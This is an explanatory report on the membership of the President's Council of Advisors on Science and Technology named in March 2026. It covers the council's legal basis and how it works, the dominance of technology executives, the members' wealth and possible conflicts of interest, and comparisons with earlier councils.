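# Technology executives on Trump's 2026 science advisory council and the question of industry influence

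## What is PCAST, and what power does it have?

On 25 March 2026, President Donald Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Twelve come from company leadership or venture investing, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist.

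PCAST is a panel of mostly outside experts who advise the president, without pay, on science and technology policy. Each president sets it up anew by executive order, picks its members and can dismiss them. Its administrative home is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director usually acts as the president's science adviser.

### From Roosevelt's board to the present council

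The White House, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, traced the council back to the Science Advisory Board that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933 and said every president since has had such a committee. But *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024), a study of PCAST from 1990 to 2023, starts the history later, in 1951, when Harry Truman's administration placed a Science Advisory Committee inside its Office of Defense Mobilization. Dwight Eisenhower moved that committee into the White House in November 1957, just after the Soviet Union launched its first Sputnik satellites, and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Presidents did not always follow its advice. John F. Kennedy went ahead with a human Moon landing even though the committee had advised against it because of the cost.

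Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. He thought it gave his agenda too little support, and one member had publicly opposed his administration's backing for supersonic passenger aircraft. Three years later Congress created OSTP and the post of its director by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017). Congress did not give an outside council the same protection. Ronald Reagan had a smaller panel that reported to his science adviser. In 1990 George H. W. Bush established PCAST under its present name with Executive Order 12700 and had it report directly to the president again. Every president since has chartered his own version. Because the council still rests on an executive order, a president who dislikes its advice can abolish it, as Nixon did.

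### Executive Order 14177

Trump created the present council with an order signed on 23 January 2025, which also revoked Joe Biden's order. Under the new order (Federal Register, 2025), the council's purpose is to unite "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government" behind American leadership in science and technology, with the larger aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." In the same section, Trump blamed "ideological dogmas" for distorting research and eroding public trust in it.

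The council can have up to 24 members. Two seats belong to White House officials, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, and a third may go to the government's chief technology officer. The president fills the rest from outside the federal government. These members must have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation," but the order reserves no share of their seats for scientists or any other group. With 13 outside members in place, eight or nine seats remained open in March 2026.

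The same two White House officials are the co-chairs. The announcement named Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and David Sacks, whom Taylor identified as the White House "AI and Crypto Czar." Most earlier councils allowed at least one co-chair from outside government. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each paired the science adviser with one, and the Obama and Biden councils had room for two. Only George H. W. Bush and Trump in his first term made the science adviser the sole chair. Evans and Matthews associate that arrangement with tighter White House control and a narrower range of topics, and they recommend at least one outside co-chair with equal authority. Under the 2025 order, the highest position an outside member can hold is vice chair.

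The council must meet regularly and answer requests from the president or the co-chairs. It must also seek information and ideas from "a broad range of stakeholders," including researchers, companies, universities, national laboratories, state, local and tribal governments, foundations and nonprofit groups. This requirement is important because the council is made up largely of executives, and it obliges them to hear from people from other backgrounds. But the order doesn't specify how they should do so or how to judge whether they have done enough.

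The order also assigns PCAST the work of two advisory panels called for by Congress, one in a 1991 law on high-performance computing and the other in a 2003 law on nanotechnology. Evans and Matthews say this work consists of two reports to Congress, each due every two years, one on federal networking and information technology programs and one on federal nanotechnology programs. Most of the council's other work depends on what the White House wants from it.

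Agency heads must give the council scientific and technological information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law permits. The co-chairs may also request security clearances for members, so that the council can advise on classified matters. Barack Obama's council had produced 39 reports, two of them classified, according to *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts*, its slide presentation about one of its reports.

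PCAST members are unpaid but may claim travel expenses. The Department of Energy provides the council's funding and administrative support. OSTP used to pay for PCAST, but the Energy Department took over after Congress cut OSTP's budget by a third in fiscal year 2012. The cut was punishment for talks with Chinese officials that a spending law had forbidden. Before the change, PCAST cost about $600,000 in an average year, according to Evans and Matthews, while two comparable advisory bodies, the National Science Board and the Defense Science Board, each cost roughly $5 million.

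The order set the council to expire on 23 January 2027, two years after signing, unless the president extended it. Trump did so on 29 September 2025 with Executive Order 14354, published in the Federal Register as *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which extends PCAST and 21 other committees until 30 September 2027. He had not yet appointed any outside members. He named the first 13 members 14 months after the founding order, leaving them about 18 months to work unless he renews the council again.

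### How a report is made

Executive Order 14177 allows subcommittees and ad hoc groups but otherwise does not specify how the council should work. Earlier councils had a fairly settled routine, which Evans and Matthews reconstructed from archives and 19 interviews with former members.

1. **The request.** A topic may come from the president or from the members, but the science adviser has to approve it, in consultation with the president and senior White House staff. Obama chose from a menu of possible studies that his council had drawn up for its first meeting, and gave priority to pandemics and faster vaccine development.
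2. **The subcommittee.** A working group of roughly ten people from outside government takes on the study. A PCAST member chairs it, often with one or two other specialists. The group meets in private and does not publish its papers, and much of the real argument happens here.
3. **The draft.** Staff and contractors do the background research and much of the writing, and the working group then revises the text.
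4. **The vote.** The full council considers the draft and approves it as its own, normally at a public meeting. PCAST (2024), for instance, livestreamed the April 2024 session at which it took up a report on the use of AI in research.
5. **Delivery.** The report goes to the president with a covering letter, and the council usually publishes it.

People other than PCAST's members can do much of the work on its reports. The council has usually had only one or two executive directors and a handful of assistants, and much of the remaining work is done by the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a research group that works for OSTP. STPI's parent organization, the Institute for Defense Analyses, reported that in fiscal year 2023 STPI supported ten PCAST working groups and contributed to the technical content, writing or review of all seven reports the council released. OSTP had also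 asked STPI to identify key issues for the council to consider. Trump's first-term council relied on STPI too, and its chairman thanked STPI's researchers at a June meeting (PCAST, 2020).

Evans and Matthews estimate that the member who leads a study needs to give it tens of hours a week, and some professors on Obama's council asked their universities to lighten their other duties. It is doubtful that the heads of very large companies can find that much time, which would make the staff even more important. Yet the present council began without a permanent head of staff. Its executive director, the roboticist Lynne Parker, left in August 2025. In April 2026, *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST*, by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, reported that the White House had not announced a successor.

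Government officials can also shape a report before the vote. George H. W. Bush's science adviser, D. Allan Bromley, sent drafts to cabinet members for comment before the council finished its recommendations. Former members told Evans and Matthews that PCAST is free to "socialize" its advice in advance, unlike the National Academies, which keep a formal distance from officials. Sharing drafts probably makes the advice easier to adopt, but it also gives the administration a chance to soften anything unwelcome.

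### Advice without authority

PCAST's only formal power is to advise. It cannot make decisions for the president, fund programs, write regulations or give orders to agencies. Its budget covers staff, travel and reports. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that some experts thought the council had too little influence on policy.

Any influence PCAST has depends heavily on the president's interest. Obama often attended his council's meetings, and Evans and Matthews think this probably gave its members a more direct effect on White House decisions. Biden met his council once or twice a year. Trump never met his first-term council, which produced three reports in about two years, one of them a routine review required by law.

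Evans and Matthews find that every PCAST since 1990 has had both an instrumental and a symbolic role. In the instrumental role, members supply advice that officials can use. In the symbolic role, their prestige lends support to what the administration is doing, which can help a president even if nobody reads the council's reports. Evans and Matthews also concede that nobody has a good measure of how often PCAST's recommendations become policy, so the best available evidence is what happened to particular reports.

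### The spectrum report of 2012

In July 2012 Obama's council proposed that federal agencies and companies share spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that phones, radar and other wireless systems use. Agencies held large parts of it, and the government usually made room for business by moving an agency off a band and reassigning the frequencies. PCAST concluded in *Realizing the Full Potential of Government-Held Spectrum to Spur Economic Growth* that this could not continue. It recommended to the president that the government immediately identify 1,000 megahertz for sharing and run a database to control access, with federal users first, registered commercial services second and everyone else third.

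The mobile carriers disliked the idea. Their trade association, CTIA, replied that cleared bands and exclusive use had made the industry's huge network investments possible, as Nextgov reported in *Government and industry urged to share airwaves* (2012). Before the end of the year, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates commercial use of the airwaves, still proposed rules for one band with the same three levels of access. The White House's *Backing PCAST, Commissioners Propose Spectrum Sharing* credited the model to the council. On 14 June 2013, Obama issued a memorandum to federal agencies, *Expanding America's Leadership in Wireless Innovation*, which promoted sharing as a way to free more spectrum. A later IDA study described the memorandum as a continuation of the council's work.

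This is about as much success as an advisory report can expect, and a president and a regulator still had to act on it. Obama had already committed in 2010 to finding 500 megahertz for wireless broadband, so he was at least somewhat open to the council's advice.

### The forensic science report of 2016

Four years later, the same president's council came into conflict with his Justice Department. It had spent a year studying forensic methods in which an examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a bite mark or the scratches on a bullet, with a sample from a known source. The members and their staff consulted about 85 experts and reviewed some 2,100 papers. PCAST found clear empirical proof of reliability for two of the seven methods it assessed and no proper tests for three. The council approved the report unanimously on 1 September 2016 and asked the attorney general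 to make sure that federal prosecutors used only scientifically valid evidence.

On the day PCAST published its report on forensic evidence, Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department considered the existing legal standards sound and would not adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit, according to Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016). The FBI called the report "erroneous" and "overbroad," according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). In 2021 the department published a longer rebuttal, denying that visual comparison is a form of measurement and that PCAST's experimental criteria are the only way to validate a method.

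The Justice Department acknowledged in that rebuttal, however, that several courts had relied on the council's report when they limited what firearms examiners could tell a jury. The council had failed to persuade the officials it was advising, but its published argument still had some effect because judges found it useful.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

The term *conflict of interest* recurs in the debate over the 2026 appointments. An adviser has one when the adviser's own money or employer could gain or lose from the advice, even if the advice is good. The council behind the spectrum report included Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, as Next TV pointed out in *President's Advisory Council Pushes Government Spectrum Sharing*. Both companies sell services that people reach over wireless networks, so the two men had a possible stake in the result. That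 does not tell us whether sharing was a bad idea or whether they were the ones who pressed for it.

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry has steered public policy toward its own interests and away from the public's. PCAST makes no rules, so an industry could capture policy through it only if officials acted on the council's advice. Officials did so in the spectrum case, but that case also set one group of companies against another, and the public may well have gained from better use of idle frequencies.

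## Who was appointed in March 2026, and who was left out?

For its first 14 months, the council had two co-chairs and no publicly known outside members. Twenty-five Members of Congress (2026), with Representative Valerie Foushee as the first signatory, complained about this in a letter to Kratsios and Sacks on 19 February 2026. They had found no recent public record of the council's membership or progress. The newest council material on OSTP's website dated from 2021, and the administration's summary of its science and technology achievements in 2025 did not mention PCAST. The signatories asked for a formal report on the council's members, initiatives, achievements over the past year and planned meetings.

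Most of the letter was about funding. The president's fiscal year 2026 budget had proposed cutting federal research and development by 22 percent, and the signatories objected that PCAST had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science. By then, Congress had rejected the deepest cuts.

Five weeks later the White House released 13 names. The timing alone does not show that the letter had any effect. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the White House had still not given a timeline for a first meeting, so part of the request remained unanswered.

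### The roster

The table lists the appointees by line of business, with the co-chairs last. Most of the positions listed come from Taylor and R&D World (2026), a trade publication. PC Gamer named two smaller companies, Nudge and Ohalo Genetics, that members run alongside their better-known interests.

| Member | Post and company | Line of business | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | AI and social media | Left Harvard without a degree |
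| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google; former president of its parent, Alphabet | AI and internet search | Master's in computer science, Stanford |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Chips | Master's in electrical engineering, Stanford |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Chips | PhD in electrical engineering, MIT |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive, Dell Technologies | Servers and computers | Left the University of Texas without a degree |
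| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman and chief technology officer, Oracle | Cloud computing | Left college without a degree |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair and former chief executive, Oracle | Cloud computing | Law degree, University of Pennsylvania |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo | Nuclear fission | PhD in nuclear engineering, MIT |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Nuclear fusion | PhD in applied plasma physics, MIT |
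| Marc Andreessen | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital | Bachelor's in computer science, University of Illinois |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder, Coinbase and Paradigm; chief executive, Nudge | Crypto, venture capital and neurotechnology | Bachelor's in computer science, Duke |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive, The Production Board and Ohalo Genetics | Investment in farming and biotechnology | Bachelor's in astrophysics, UC Berkeley |
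| John Martinis | Professor of physics, UC Santa Barbara; chief technology officer, Qolab | Quantum computing | PhD in physics, UC Berkeley |
| David Sacks (co-chair) | White House Special Advisor for AI & Crypto | Government and venture capital | Law degree, University of Chicago |
| Michael Kratsios (co-chair) | Director, OSTP | Government, formerly investment | Bachelor's in politics, Princeton |

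Seven of the 13 appointees come from six large technology companies. Oracle is the only company with two seats. Su and Dell are the only members who had served on a PCAST before, and Su and Catz are the only women.

Some of the members also have personal links to the co-chairs. Friedberg and Sacks host a podcast together, *All-In*, and R&D World noted that both Sacks and Kratsios are former associates of the investor Peter Thiel. *Billionaires dominate Donald Trump's science and technology committee* (Maddock, 2026) reports that Sacks was an early chief operating officer of PayPal and that Kratsios used to work for Thiel. The co-chairs, neither of whom trained as a scientist, therefore share a background in technology investing with several of the people they supervise, though this does not explain how Friedberg got his seat.

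### The White House's reasons

The White House explained its choices mostly by praising the appointees. Its release said the council brought together the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology." Sacks, in a post that MeriTalk reproduced, called them "thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology." Neither statement gives a criterion for choosing the head of a chip company over its chief scientist, or a venture capitalist over a chemist. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the journal Nature.

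Kenny Evans of Rice University, a co-author of the PCAST history discussed above, told Nature that a council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities. He described the new members' expertise as "narrowly focused on AI, quantum and nuclear fusion" in the report, which Scientific American republished as *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. The administration lists AI first and quantum information second among its research priorities, and it wants to quadruple commercial nuclear power by 2050. Evans's explanation fits the roster well, but it explains the choice of fields better than the choice of people, because all three fields have plenty of university researchers and the president appointed only one of them.

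The council's official focus is harder to match with its members. According to the release, PCAST will concentrate on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies bring for American workers. Kratsios repeated this in his own post and added the goal of keeping the United States in the lead. Sacks instead promised recommendations to ensure that America "leads – and wins" in AI and other advanced technologies. The two aims can conflict. A policy that speeds up the use of AI in offices might help the country's AI companies but put some office workers out of work, and a council with a mandate for both would have to decide how much weight to give each.

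### Scientific credentials

Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026) noted an "almost complete absence of scientists" among the appointees. That is fair if a scientist is someone who does research for a living, but it understates the council's technical training. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard all earned doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in their companies' fields. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Membership is a high professional honor, and existing members elect new ones. Including Martinis, six of the 13 appointees have a doctorate in science or engineering, belong to the academy, or both.

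Martinis, the only university scientist on the council, has the strongest scientific record of the group. He shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for observing quantum effects in systems far larger than single atoms, and he served on a National Academies committee that assessed the feasibility of quantum computing. He also co-founded Qolab, a company that is trying to build quantum computers, so he has a business interest in a field that the administration ranks second among its research priorities.

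Laura Greene, a Florida State University physicist who served on Biden's council, praised both Martinis and Su as outstanding in science and technology. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized the council as a whole. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes her as saying of the members, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." Her claim about credentials is too sweeping, given the members' doctorates. A better criticism is that their credentials are concentrated in computing, electrical engineering and physics. The council can judge a chip design or a reactor proposal without much help, but it would have to rely on others for questions about vaccines or fisheries.

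### How rich the members are

On 26 March, Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires and put the combined wealth of the corporate chiefs at more than $900 billion. Four days later, R&D World added up individual estimates and got a slightly lower total of roughly $883 billion for nine people. It took the five largest fortunes from Bloomberg's index: Brin ($220 billion), Zuckerberg ($191 billion), Ellison ($186 billion), Dell ($140 billion) and Huang ($137 billion). The other four came from Forbes: Catz ($2.9 billion), Ehrsam ($2.3 billion), Andreessen ($1.9 billion) and Su ($1.3 billion).

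The first five, all men, hold about 99 percent of that total, so estimates of the council's wealth in the hundreds of billions almost entirely reflect their fortunes.

DeWitte falls just short of the nine on his disclosed shares in Oklo, the nuclear company he runs. R&D World valued the stake at about $513 million, counting 11.3 million shares from a January filing with the securities regulator. Its *A financial stake in AI* (2026) gives a value of about $981 million, based on a March filing for 21.5 million shares, including those in family trusts and in his spouse's name. The larger figure is more useful for judging what the household could gain or lose. R&D World found no reliable public estimate for Friedberg, Mumgaard or Martinis.

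Maddock counted eight billionaires on 27 March, not nine, but named only six, so it is impossible to tell which of the nine is missing. Maddock also put Huang at $154.8 billion and Dell at $151.4 billion, well above Bloomberg's figures three days later. By May, the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* put the group's combined wealth at more than a trillion dollars. The Project campaigns against corporate power in government and has a reason to prefer a big number, but the claim is plausible. These fortunes consist largely of company shares, and a rise of about 13 percent would bring R&D World's total to a trillion.

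### Who is missing

Several of the best-known people in AI are not on the list. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that it does not include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, or any Microsoft executive. Nobody from Anthropic is on the list either. Goldman gave no reason for the absences she noted.

Trump's past quarrels don't reliably explain who was left out, even in the case of Musk, a famously difficult ally who had led the administration's Department of Government Efficiency. In August 2024 Trump accused Zuckerberg of having plotted against him during the 2020 election and raised the prospect of life in prison, yet Zuckerberg now has a seat. Altman was left out even though he gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration. Some of those missing may have declined an invitation or never wanted one.

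Some of the companies left out have business ties to council members. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Oracle has a large contract with OpenAI. But an investor or supplier does not have the same interests as the company itself, and may not know how its models behave in testing. Among the developers of the most advanced models, only Google and Meta have one of their own people on the council.

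The lack of a biologist drew the sharpest reaction from scientists. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote on Bluesky that it left the country "unbelievably ill prepared for an age of biotechnology." Friedberg's company works in plant genetics and Ehrsam's in neurotechnology, so the council has some commercial experience in the life sciences, but neither man is a research biologist. The council also has no physician or social scientist.

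In March this was mostly a complaint about balance. It became a practical problem in October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning work that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Judging how much an AI model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen requires knowledge of both laboratory biology and AI. Trump's order allows the council to get that knowledge from outside by setting up technical advisory groups, but those groups can only assist it and give it preliminary information. The council's members decide what the final report says.

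The council has no representative of workers or consumers, such as a union official, labor economist or consumer advocate, even though the White House named the American workforce as the council's main subject. Many members are large employers who know firsthand how companies use new technology, but they see its effects on jobs from the employer's side. The order's list of groups that the council must consult does not name unions or consumer organizations, which would most clearly fall under "non-profit organizations."

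### The open seats

More appointments could fill some of these gaps, and the White House promised them "in the near future." News reports disagree about how many members Trump could add. Evans said as many as 11, since the limit is 24 and 13 have been appointed, but Ars Technica counted nine vacancies.

Nine is the better figure because the order counts the two co-chairs toward the limit (*President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Federal Register, 2025). The figure drops to eight if Kratsios adds the chief technology officer.

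If Trump gave all nine open seats to university scientists, they and Martinis would number ten, against the 12 executives and investors already on the council. With 11 open seats, the two groups could have been equal in number. Under the current order, the business members will keep their majority among the outside advisers unless some of them leave.

The administration seems not to have appointed any more members since March. In *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), a page dated 26 October 2026, the White House still wrote of having appointed the "first members," the same phrase it had used seven months earlier. None of the 13 is known to have left.

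## How does the membership differ from that of earlier councils?

John Martinis is the present council's only university scientist, so academics make up 8 percent of its members. They held 7 of 13 seats (54 percent) in Trump's first term and 19 of 28 (68 percent) under Joe Biden, according to the Nature article that Scientific American republished. Nature also found that every PCAST since 2001, apart from Trump's two, has had at least ten academic researchers.

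The table compares the last five councils on a few more points. It leaves out chairs and co-chairs and counts university presidents as academics. The totals for Trump's first term and Biden come from Nature. The Bush and Obama rows count the posts listed for each president's first members in MIT News' *Bush names Vest to advisory post* (2001) and the White House's *President Obama Announces Members of Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2009).

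| Council | Members | Academics | Industry | Sitting company chief executives | Main fields | Months from inauguration to first members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush (December 2001) | 22 | 7 (32%) | 12 | 4 | Computing, telecommunications, engineering, plant biology, medicine | 11 |
| Barack Obama (April 2009) | 17 | 12 (71%) | 4 | 1 | Climate, ecology, physics, chemistry, medicine, energy, economics, computing | 3 |
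| Trump, first term (June 2020) | 13 | 7 (54%) | 6 | 1 | AI, quantum science, materials, engineering, astrophysics, cancer medicine | 33 |
| Joe Biden (2021–2025) | 28 | 19 (68%) | 9, including people from government | 2 | Climate, medicine, physics, engineering, computing, mathematics, social science | 8 |
| Trump, second term (March 2026) | 13 | 1 (8%) | 12 | 8 | AI, chips, cloud computing, quantum computing, nuclear power, investment | 14 |

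A few people, such as the head of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation on Bush's council, fit neither main column. Bush's 12 industry members include the presidents of two trade associations. Two of the eight chief executives on the present council, David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam, run fairly small companies. Trump took longer to appoint the present council than Obama took to appoint his, but less than half as long as he took in his own first term.

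### Why the published counts disagree

The American Institute of Physics (AIP), a federation of physical science societies, has a different figure for Trump's first term. Taylor, writing for its news service, counted 15 members, including eight university scientists and two chief executives.

Both counts are probably right. Nature's matches the council's membership in mid-2020. PCAST's *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) lists 13 members besides the chair for a meeting that June. Seven had university posts and six worked for companies. Taylor counted everyone who served at any time, and the membership changed. Darío Gil, the head of research at IBM, left to join the National Science Board, AIP reported. Taylor's two extra people seem to be one academic and one chief executive. The academic share is therefore almost the same in both counts, at 54 percent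 in Nature's and 53 percent in Taylor's.

The members of Biden's council are harder to count. It started with 27 members plus three co-chairs, according to *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2021). Three of the 27 had left by the end of 2022, and one new member, the university president Dennis Assanis, joined. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) therefore lists 28 names, including the three co-chairs. Nature said its count of 28 excluded chairs. Either it counted everyone who was an ordinary member at some point (27 plus Assanis), or it used the later total and overlooked that this included the co-chairs. Academics make up roughly two-thirds on either reading.

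Who counts as an academic is also somewhat debatable. Ash Carter, a former defense secretary on Biden's council, directed a policy center at Harvard. Because Martinis also has a post at Qolab, a strict reader could put the present council's academic share at zero. None of these choices comes close to eliminating the gap between the present council and the others.

### The nearest precedent

Nature's statement that other councils had at least ten academics was not true of George W. Bush's council at first. When the White House (2001) announced his 22 choices that December, only seven worked at universities, and six of them ran the university. Bush reached ten later, by enlarging the council. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *President Appoints 14 New Members to PCAST* (2006) put the new total at 38, including two co-chairs. Five of the newcomers worked at universities, according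 to the posts listed in Nextgov's *Bush names 14 new PCAST members* (2006). If the original seven had all kept their jobs, that would make 12 academics among 36 ordinary members, or a third.

Industry was the largest group on Bush's council from the start, according to The Washington Post's *Industry dominates Trump's new council of science advisers* (2019). The article contrasted this with the councils of Bill Clinton, Obama and Bush's father, which had more academics than industry scientists. Bush's co-chair from outside government, Floyd Kvamme, was a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. The precedents for an industry majority and for a venture capitalist in one of the top posts therefore date back at least 25 years.

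The 2026 list is unusual in how few people it includes from outside industry. Bush and Trump both began with 12 people from industry, but Bush also appointed ten others: seven academics, the heads of a foundation and the American Red Cross, and a former director of the National Science Foundation. Trump appointed only one other person, Martinis.

### What the open seats could change

Trump's first-term council also started with almost no academics. Six of its first seven members worked for companies (Thomas and Ambrose, 2019, *Trump Reconstitutes the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). The White House said at the time that it would name more members in the "near future," the same phrase it used in 2026, and OSTP said several of them would be academics.

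They kept that promise. The next month two professors, Shannon Blunt of the University of Kansas and Dorota Grejner-Brzezinska of Ohio State University, joined the council just before its first meeting, according to E&E News' *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel*. By June 2020 academics had a majority of one.

This is a good reason not to treat the March 2026 list as final. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also promised "representation from leading American scientists and technologists from industry, academia, and government." But in 2019 the first academics joined within weeks, whereas this time the White House seems to have added nobody in the seven months to late October. The first-term council also filled slowly, with 13 of its 16 planned members in place in June 2020.

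Even if academics filled all nine open seats, they would hold 10 of 22 (45 percent), a smaller share than in Trump's first term and much smaller than under Biden. Matching Bush's first council, with 7 academics out of 22, would require academics to fill six of the nine open seats.

### From research heads to chief executives

The industry members' professional backgrounds have changed too. According to Taylor, most industry members of earlier councils were chief technology officers or heads of research. In Trump's first term, five of the seven industry members fitted that description. Gil ran a network of laboratories with more than 3,000 researchers, A. N. Sreeram managed a research budget of more than $1 billion at the chemical company Dow, and Shane Wall directed HP's laboratories.

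Biden's council followed the same pattern, according to the roster in Thomas and colleagues. Its members included William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Phil Venables, who was in charge of information security at Google Cloud. The only members running companies at the time were Lisa Su of AMD and Joe Kiani of the medical device maker Masimo.

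In 2026, Nvidia's seat went to Jensen Huang, its chief executive, and Google's to Sergey Brin, its co-founder. At least nine of the 12 business members founded or co-founded a company they are known for. Among the members from the six large technology companies, only Larry Ellison has a technical title, and he is also executive chairman.

Bush's rosters do not appear to fit the older pattern, although Taylor wrote that the pattern held under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Four of Bush's 12 industry members in 2001 were sitting chief executives, and none was a head of research or chief technology officer. Six of the 14 people he added in 2006 were also chief executives, and only one, Tadataka Yamada of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led a company's research. The 2026 council differs sharply from the last three and partly resembles Bush's.

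A company's chief scientist is likely to know more than its chief executive about what a technology can do and where it fails, and has fewer other demands on their time. The chief executive knows more about costs, customers and supply, and can commit the company to something immediately. Both work for a company with a stake in the council's advice, but founders usually also have far more of their own money in the company. The shift toward founders and chief executives therefore probably brought larger conflicts of interest onto the council, along with more business experience.

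### Familiar companies and familiar people

Executives of big technology companies served on the council long before 2026. Michael Dell joined Bush's council in 2001 while running Dell, and Su served under Biden. Eric Schmidt was chairman and chief executive of Google and a member of Apple's board when Obama appointed him in 2009. The White House's *PCAST Members* lists him as still a member years later, when he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

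AMD has now had its chief executive on three councils, including Bush's, to which he appointed Hector Ruiz, one of Su's predecessors, in 2006. Microsoft had someone on the Bush, Obama and Biden councils but has nobody on the current one.

Wealthy members without scientific training are not new either. Thomas and colleagues described one of Biden's appointees, Penny Pritzker, as a "billionaire businesswoman" who was neither a scientist nor an engineer, though she did have government experience from running the Commerce Department under Obama. Critics who object to any technology executive on the council would also have to object to most recent councils, so their better argument is about proportion. Schmidt was the only sitting company chief executive among Obama's 17 original ordinary members, compared with eight among 13 on the present council.

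### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Biden administration gave AI chief executives similar weight on a different panel, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The Department of Homeland Security announced the board in April 2024 to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport.

Thirteen of its 22 members, or 59 percent, were chief executives, compared with 62 percent of Trump's 13 appointees. The board's chief executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, along with Huang and Su. Its only university scientist was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford.

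The two panels differ in the earlier one's other eight members. Damon Hewitt and Maya Wiley led national civil-rights organizations. Alexandra Reeve Givens ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights, and two more members studied the social effects of AI. The remaining three were public officials: the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and Biden's OSTP director. The current PCAST has nobody from a civil-rights or consumer group, and its only public officials are the two co-chairs.

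Critics still objected that the board had too many technology companies and that it asked people to advise on the safety of products they sold. The board's purpose gives the department a partial defense. These companies built or operated many of the systems the board was concerned with, so the board needed their cooperation in a way that a council on all of science does not.

The board produced one main document, a voluntary framework in November 2024 that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators and others. In January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board's. The board had lasted about nine months, too short a time to tell whether the civil-rights members changed what the executives would have recommended.

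### The dispute over breadth

Scientists have objected to the fields represented on the 2026 list as much as to the members' employers. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist, objected to the lack of a biologist and described biotechnology as "a race we are already beginning to lose." FABBS, which represents behavioral and brain scientists, found it unclear how the members could do their job with so little experience in science, research or policy. The American Educational Research Association was milder. Its *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) contrasts the emphasis on AI and quantum technology with the breadth of earlier councils, and notes that PCAST also advises on matters affecting the National Institutes of Health and the federal institute for education research.

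These groups want a voice and, presumably, funding for their fields. FABBS had done well under Biden, whose council held an event for behavioral and social scientists in 2023 and published a report in early 2025 on using their findings in policy. Not every society complained. Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, a notice for a federation of biology societies, recorded without further comment that Martinis was the only academic so far.

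The rosters support Cooper, however. Each of the four previous councils had at least one life scientist or physician among its ordinary members:

- Bush appointed Charles Arntzen, a plant biologist, and Bernadine Healy, a former director of the National Institutes of Health.
- Obama appointed the plant geneticist Barbara Schaal and the geriatrician Christine Cassel.
- Trump's own first-term council had Hussein Tawbi, a cancer specialist, and Sharon Hrynkow, who trained in neuroscience.
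- Biden's had several, including the immunologist Vicki Sato and the physician Lisa Cooper.

The current council is also narrower by other measures. Three of its members belong to one of the three national academies of science, engineering and medicine, compared with 20 of Biden's appointees (National Academies, 2021). Two of its 13 members are women, compared with half of Biden's council and six of the 13 members of Trump's council in June 2020.

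Earlier councils support Kenny Evans's point that membership follows the president's priorities. Bush enlarged his council in 2006 after giving it the work of a disbanded advisory committee on information technology, and many of the people he added came from computing and telecommunications. Biden, who wanted advice on pandemics and climate change, appointed physicians and climate scientists.

Laura Greene's praise for Martinis and Su as scientists is also compatible with Cooper's complaint, because a council with two outstanding members can still have too little expertise in biology.

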